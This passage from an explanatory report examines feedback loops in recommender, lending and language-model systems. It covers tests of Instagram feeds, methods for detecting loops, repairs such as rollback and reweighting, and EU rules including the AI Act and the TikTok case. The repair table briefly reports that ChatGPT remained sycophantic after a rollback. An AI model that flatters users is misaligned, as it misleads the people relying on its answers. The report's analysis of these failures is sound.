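*I Created a Completely Fresh Instagram Account* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a reporter's test of Instagram in November 2026, which had a much more alarming result. She searched for neutral terms such as "synagogue" and "rabbi", and the results mixed ordinary posts about Jewish culture with hateful memes and conspiracy theories. She tapped on some of the hateful posts and looked through several accounts that shared such material, but did not like or follow anything. Antisemitic conspiracy theories appeared in her home feed within 20 minutes and filled it within an hour. When she repeated the searches, they returned almost only bigoted and conspiratorial posts.

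The test's single account is enough to show that a new user can quickly get such a feed. The change in the search results also fits a reinforcing loop in which taps on hateful posts bring more of them. However, it isn't clear how much the neutral searches contributed, because no second account made the same searches and tapped only on posts about travel or history. A third account that searched for nothing would have shown what Instagram offers any newcomer. Meta responded that creating an account to engage with certain content "is not representative of any genuine, legitimate use case". That is a fair objection to using this test to estimate how common such feeds are, but it does not explain why Instagram recommended the posts.

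The YouTube and Instagram findings are compatible. They concern different platforms and years, and the YouTube accounts began with 60 videos from a real person's history rather than a few searches. An average across many accounts can also hide a rare route to extreme content that a determined user might find.

### Choosing between the methods

The methods differ mainly in who can use them and who bears the cost.

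| Method | Access needed | Cost to users | Delay | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift and accuracy alarms | Live data and outcomes | None | Short for data, longer for outcomes | The cause of a change, loops that have settled |
| Noise in predictions | Control of published predictions | Slightly worse predictions | Until the next prediction | Uniform effects, most loops through retraining |
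| Random predictions | Control of decisions | Possibly severe | Until outcomes are known | Small effects, effects that cancel out |
| Holdout group | Control of who gets the system | Loss of the system's benefits | Weeks to years | Influence between groups |
| Recorded probabilities | Some random choices and a full log | Occasional poor choices | Until rare choices build up | Options never shown, changes in people's tastes |
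| Simulation | A model of users and their surroundings | None | Minutes to days | Anything the model leaves out |
| Test accounts | An ordinary account | None | Hours to days | How real people respond |
| Donated records | Volunteers | Some loss of privacy | Weeks to months | What people would have done otherwise |

Noise and recorded probabilities suit systems that make millions of small decisions, because the test does little harm to each person and the operator can keep it running. A hospital makes fewer decisions, and each matters more, so it has more reason to use a holdout group. Outsiders can usually use only the last two methods, so they can seldom see whether a company's model learned from the behaviour they observed.

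### Applying the methods to language models

Most of these tests assume that the system produces a number or chooses from a list, but recent work has begun to consider language models that help create and select their own training examples. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) treats this as the same kind of loop as a prediction that changes later data. It presents ways to calculate margins of error for the point where repeated training would settle, which requires estimating how strongly the data respond to the model. This is useful when a developer already knows that its model's output returns as training data, but many chatbot loops run through users or the web, which makes the output's path back into the training data harder to trace.

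A developer could adapt the noise method by randomising something harmless in the text. For each of 1,000 topics, the developer might toss a coin to choose whether the chatbot says "for example" or "for instance". If the next version tends to use the same phrase as its predecessor on the same topics, its training data probably includes the earlier answers. The developer would not need to know whether they got there through saved conversations, reused examples or web pages. The test would have detected the kind of reuse that probably helped to spread OpenAI's goblins, but it would not show whether false claims return as easily as phrases do.

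When a feedback loop runs through a chatbot's memory of its users, part of it is easier to test. The company can generate a second answer to the same question without the stored notes about the user and compare it with the answer the user saw. Nobody sees the second answer, so the test doesn't affect users. The comparison shows whether past conversations are changing the chatbot's answers. To find out whether those answers are also changing users' beliefs, the company would have to switch memory off for a random group of people and follow them over time.

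## Repairing a system after the loop has run

Fixing the fault that started a feedback loop does not undo the loop's effects. Suppose a lender's payment software recorded on-time repayments from one town as late. The lender's model learned that people there were bad risks and refused most of them, so few new repayments came in to correct the mistake. When someone fixes the software three years later, the false records are still in the database and the model still reflects them. Some residents have given up applying, and other companies' software may rely on the old risk scores. No single repair deals with all of this entrenchment.

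### What stays behind

How long the false records matter depends on how far back the training data go. The table shows the share of training data from before the fix, assuming the lender adds the same number of records every day and its data begin with the three affected years.

| Time since the fix | Model trained on the last 180 days | Model trained on the whole history |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 50% | 92% |
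| 180 days | 0% | 86% |
| 1 year | 0% | 75% |
| 3 years | 0% | 50% |
| 9 years | 0% | 25% |

The affected share falls faster if the system collects more records each year. If the number of new records doubled every year, the share after one clean year would be 47% instead of 75%. The table shows how long the affected years continue to influence the model, not how wrong the model is, because most records from those years concern other towns and are accurate.

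A short window speeds up recovery, but it also speeds up the damage while a loop is running, as in the urn model of police patrols and the intensive-care simulation. The loop can still affect the model after the share of false records falls to 0%. During those 180 days, a model that had learned partly from the false records was still deciding who got a loan. It kept refusing people from the town, so the window now contains hardly any true records about them. The effect of this gap depends on how the model treats places with little data. In the simulation of restaurant recommendations, restaurants with no visits for four months dropped out.

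Repairing a system may not return the people it affected to their earlier position. A small firm that closed because it couldn't get a loan will not reopen just because the lender corrected its database. Milder changes can also last. For example, people on X followed conservative accounts after switching on the platform's algorithm, and they may keep following them.

The effects on other software are the easiest to overlook. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, describes "undeclared consumers", systems that use a model's output without the knowledge of the team that runs it. Suppose a credit-card program uses the lender's scores and has learned to subtract ten percentage points for people from the town, because they default less often than their scores imply. A resident with a true risk of 25% used to have a score of 35%, which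 the card program correctly adjusted to 25%. After the lender's repair, the score is 25%, the card program lowers it to 15%, and it offers too much credit. If several programs each correct the one before, improving any one of them can make the whole system worse.

Two systems can also form a loop without exchanging data directly. Sculley and colleagues give the example of a web page on which one system chooses the products and another chooses the related reviews. A change in the products alters which reviews people click, and vice versa. If an operator repairs only the product system, the review system could push customers back towards the old products because it learned from clicks made during the faulty period. Such loops can also join separate companies, such as two investment firms whose models react to each other's trades.

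The paper suggests restricting who can use a model's output, so that its owners know whom to warn. A team can also keep a frozen copy of the old output until the teams that use it have tested the new one. But the frozen copy goes out of date, and somebody has to maintain both versions. These arguments come from engineering experience, and the paper does not measure how often dependencies on a model's output block a repair.

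### What each repair can reach

The table lists seven repairs and, where available, results from the experiments, simulations and company reports in earlier sections. These results are not comparable because they come from different systems with different goals.

| Repair | What it changes | What it leaves in place | Measured benefit or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback to an earlier version | The model in use | The data and the process that produced the fault | ChatGPT's took about 24 hours, and the restored model was still sycophantic |
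| Deleting data and retraining | The records and the next model | Missing records, people's habits, copies elsewhere | Dropping records corrected patrol shares in the urn model, but lost 82% of discoveries when patrols were split 90 to 10 |
| Deliberate exploration | Which outcomes the operator sees | Old records, tastes that have already changed | In one simulation, a little noise made users' interests shift faster, and more noise slowed the shift |
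| Reweighting | How much each record counts | Cases with no records at all | At Alexa, oversampling narrowed the accuracy gap between groups of speakers with no overall loss |
| Re-ranking | The order of the list | The underlying model | In simulated Boston, 54% to 75% fewer unvisited venues, for up to 15% less accuracy |
| A different metric | What the system rewards | Habits and connections formed under the old metric | After Facebook gave angry reactions no weight, users saw less misinformation and were as active as before |
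| A user's reset of personalisation | One person's stored history | The shared model, other users' data, followed accounts | No direct measurement |

Rollback is usually the fastest repair, but the restored version will go wrong in the same way if the loop is still there. If the video platform whose prediction doubled restored its first model and changed nothing else, a few retrainings would bring the prediction most of the way back to 20 minutes.

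Deleting affected data makes a model's estimates less precise. If the lender deletes its three affected years and keeps the clean one, it loses three quarters of its records, which roughly doubles the random error. A milder option is to keep everything and count each clean record three times. The affected years' share then falls from 75% to 50%, and the data give about as much precision as three years of equally weighted records, instead of four. Correcting the records is the best option where it is possible. The lender may be able to recover the true payment dates from bank statements, but these can't show whether the people it refused would have repaid.

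Deleting training data also doesn't change a model until somebody retrains it, and retraining that model doesn't change others that have already learned from its output. For example, OpenAI's filter for creature words came too late for GPT-5.5.

Exploration is the only repair in the table that deliberately collects the missing outcomes, which no reweighting can replace.

Re-ranking and a new metric change what people see from now on, so they can gradually improve the data too. A re-ranked restaurant list sends diners to neglected places, and their visits enter the next round of training. If the operator removes the re-ranking before those visits have accumulated, the old pattern will probably return. A new metric is usually another proxy, and may have faults that take years to appear. Facebook adopted one such proxy, its points for meaningful interaction, as an improvement on what came before.

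A reset lets a user start again without waiting for the company to act. It gives the recommender a blank history, but the recommender has already learned from millions of other people and will respond to the first few clicks as it did before. Without a reset, the influence of an old history can fade slowly, as it did on the homepages of the automated YouTube accounts that switched to centrist videos. A reset should remove that delay if it clears all the data on past behaviour that the homepage uses, though it would not unfollow any accounts.

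### Remedies that researchers tested over many rounds

A repair that passes its first test may still fail after the next few retrainings. Suppose a music app reserves three of the ten places in each list for new artists but always puts them at the bottom, where few people click. Their share of places immediately rises from 10% to 30%, so the repair passes its test. Retraining on the few clicks they get then lowers the model's estimate of how much listeners like new artists. The artists keep their three places because of the quota, but they are now even less likely to move up the list.

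According to Pagan and colleagues, fairness measures that succeed at first often do worse after several rounds of decisions, and some have widened the gap between groups. This is probably because their designers assumed a fixed population, while the decisions were changing it.

Few studies check for this. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, a 2025 review by Theodor Stoecker and two colleagues, looked for remedies tested while the model kept updating, either in a simulation or on live users. The search found 347 papers, of which 24 qualified, 22 of them about recommender systems. Comparing 24 with 347 overstates the shortage, since many of the 347 were about something else. But the reviewers also infer, from the survey of 127 studies mentioned earlier, that their requirement excludes around 90% of research.

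The 22 recommender studies break down as follows:

| How researchers tested the remedy | Studies | Measured only performance | Measured only fairness | Measured both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation only | 12 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Live users, with or without a simulation | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |

Performance here often means click rates or similar measures, so seven of the ten live tests could not show whether the remedy made the system fairer. This gap is serious because clicks may be the proxy that the loop exaggerated, and a remedy that raises them could be removing a bias or strengthening it. Of the 24 studies, 71% had at least one author from industry, which probably explains how the researchers got access to live users and why they measured what companies usually measure.

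The review sorts remedies by type without comparing how well they work. Seventeen of the 24 changed the way the model learns, for example by reweighting or altering its reward, while only three changed its output afterwards. These counts reflect what researchers have tried more than what an operator should choose. The reviewers also point out that a loop which makes items popular can be useful if the items are good, so a remedy that suppresses everything popular would also suppress some items that deserve their popularity.

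### Duties under European law

Paragraph 4 of *Article 15* of the European Union's AI Act covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market or into service. Developers must eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must address any such "feedback loops" with appropriate mitigation measures. High-risk systems include software that assesses people's creditworthiness and AI in many medical devices.

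This duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept the paragraph's wording but postponed it along with other rules for high-risk systems. The duty will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by use, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards meant to spell out these duties were late. Only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that it keeps up to date.

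Even then the duty will have gaps. A system already in use on the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, although public authorities must make their systems comply by 2 August 2030. Routine retraining may well not count as a design change, so a private lender's existing loop could stay outside the rules. The phrase "continue to learn" plainly covers a model that updates itself, but less clearly covers one with fixed weights whose outputs return through its inputs. The duty also concerns biased outputs, so it does not obviously cover a system that spreads false claims or pursues a poor proxy.

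The 2026 regulation also makes it easier to repair biased systems. A lender struggles to tell whether its model treats ethnic groups differently if it is not allowed to record anyone's ethnicity. The new Article 4a lets developers and users of AI systems process such sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases. For systems outside the high-risk category, and for organisations that use high-risk ones, it specifically mentions cases where outputs influence later inputs. Developers and users must delete the data once they have corrected the bias. But a feedback loop may bring the bias back a few retrainings later, when the lender no longer has the data that would reveal it.

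Social media feeds mostly come under another law, the Digital Services Act. Platforms must explain the main factors behind their recommendations and any options users have for changing those factors. The largest platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also offer a version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling. They must assess and reduce serious risks their systems create for society. A feed without profiling can still contain a feedback loop, for instance if it ranks posts by total clicks.

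Regulators have begun to apply these rules to feedback loops. On 6 November 2026 the European Commission announced that the "rabbit hole effect" of TikTok's feed appeared to violate the Act (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). The Commission objects that TikTok recommends more of whatever type of video someone interacts with, even when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that TikTok had identified some of these problems in its risk assessments. According to the Commission, TikTok failed to analyse them properly or add suitable safeguards. TikTok can still contest the findings, and faces a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue if the Commission confirms them.

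Officials called the TikTok case the first time that EU regulators had directly challenged the engagement-based recommender of a major platform. A July finding against Instagram and Facebook for addictive design, reported in MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026), was a partial precedent. It covered personalised recommendations together with infinite scrolling, autoplay and notifications. The TikTok case is narrower, so it is a better test of whether the Act applies to the feedback loop itself. Its outcome will also matter for repairs, because the safeguards a company might adopt are very different. It could re-rank videos, for example by limiting how many about sadness appear in a row, or change what the recommender learns by rewarding something other than engagement.

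### Why freezing the system is rarely enough

If an operator stops retraining a model after the loop has run, the damage remains. The lender's frozen model would keep treating the town's residents as bad risks for as long as it stayed in use. Even a model frozen before anything went wrong gets steadily less accurate as the world changes. The lender's model would not account for a new employer that had made the town richer, and a frozen restaurant recommender might never suggest a place that opened last month.

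Some loops also repair errors by themselves. In one simulation by Pagan and colleagues, new data on users' behaviour corrected the understated interests. If the platform had stopped collecting those data on the first day, the error would have remained.

Freezing a model sometimes works better than continuing to update it, as it did in one intensive-care simulation where the predictions had corrupted the records. The choice depends on whether the feedback loop or changes in the outside world harm the model more. An operator can find out by keeping a frozen copy and comparing its predictions with the live model's. The comparison must use cases that neither model influenced, such as a holdout group. Otherwise the live model has an unfair advantage, because some outcomes will have moved towards its predictions.

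A middle course is to keep retraining the model but protect part of the data from its influence. Sculley and colleagues recommend making some of the system's choices at random or isolating certain data from the model. They say the correct solution in theory is an algorithm that balances learning against immediate reward, but warn that such algorithms may not cope with the huge number of options in many real systems.

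Making some decisions at random can lose money and harm people. Suppose the lender's model predicts that 35% of the applicants it rejects from the town would default. The lender chooses 100 of them at random and lends each €5,000, and 15 default. Given the sample size, the true rate is probably between about 8% and 22%, so the lender can be confident that the model is wrong. If it loses 60% of the money on each bad loan, the experiment costs €45,000 before counting interest from the other 85 borrowers. Those 85 got loans the model would have denied them, and future applicants from the town will benefit too. But 15 people now have a default on their record, and about 35 would have one if the model had been right.

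The lender could reduce these losses by experimenting only with applicants just below its cut-off, whom the model rates as the most likely to repay of the rejected applicants. But it would then learn least about the people with the worst scores, who may include those the false records harmed most.
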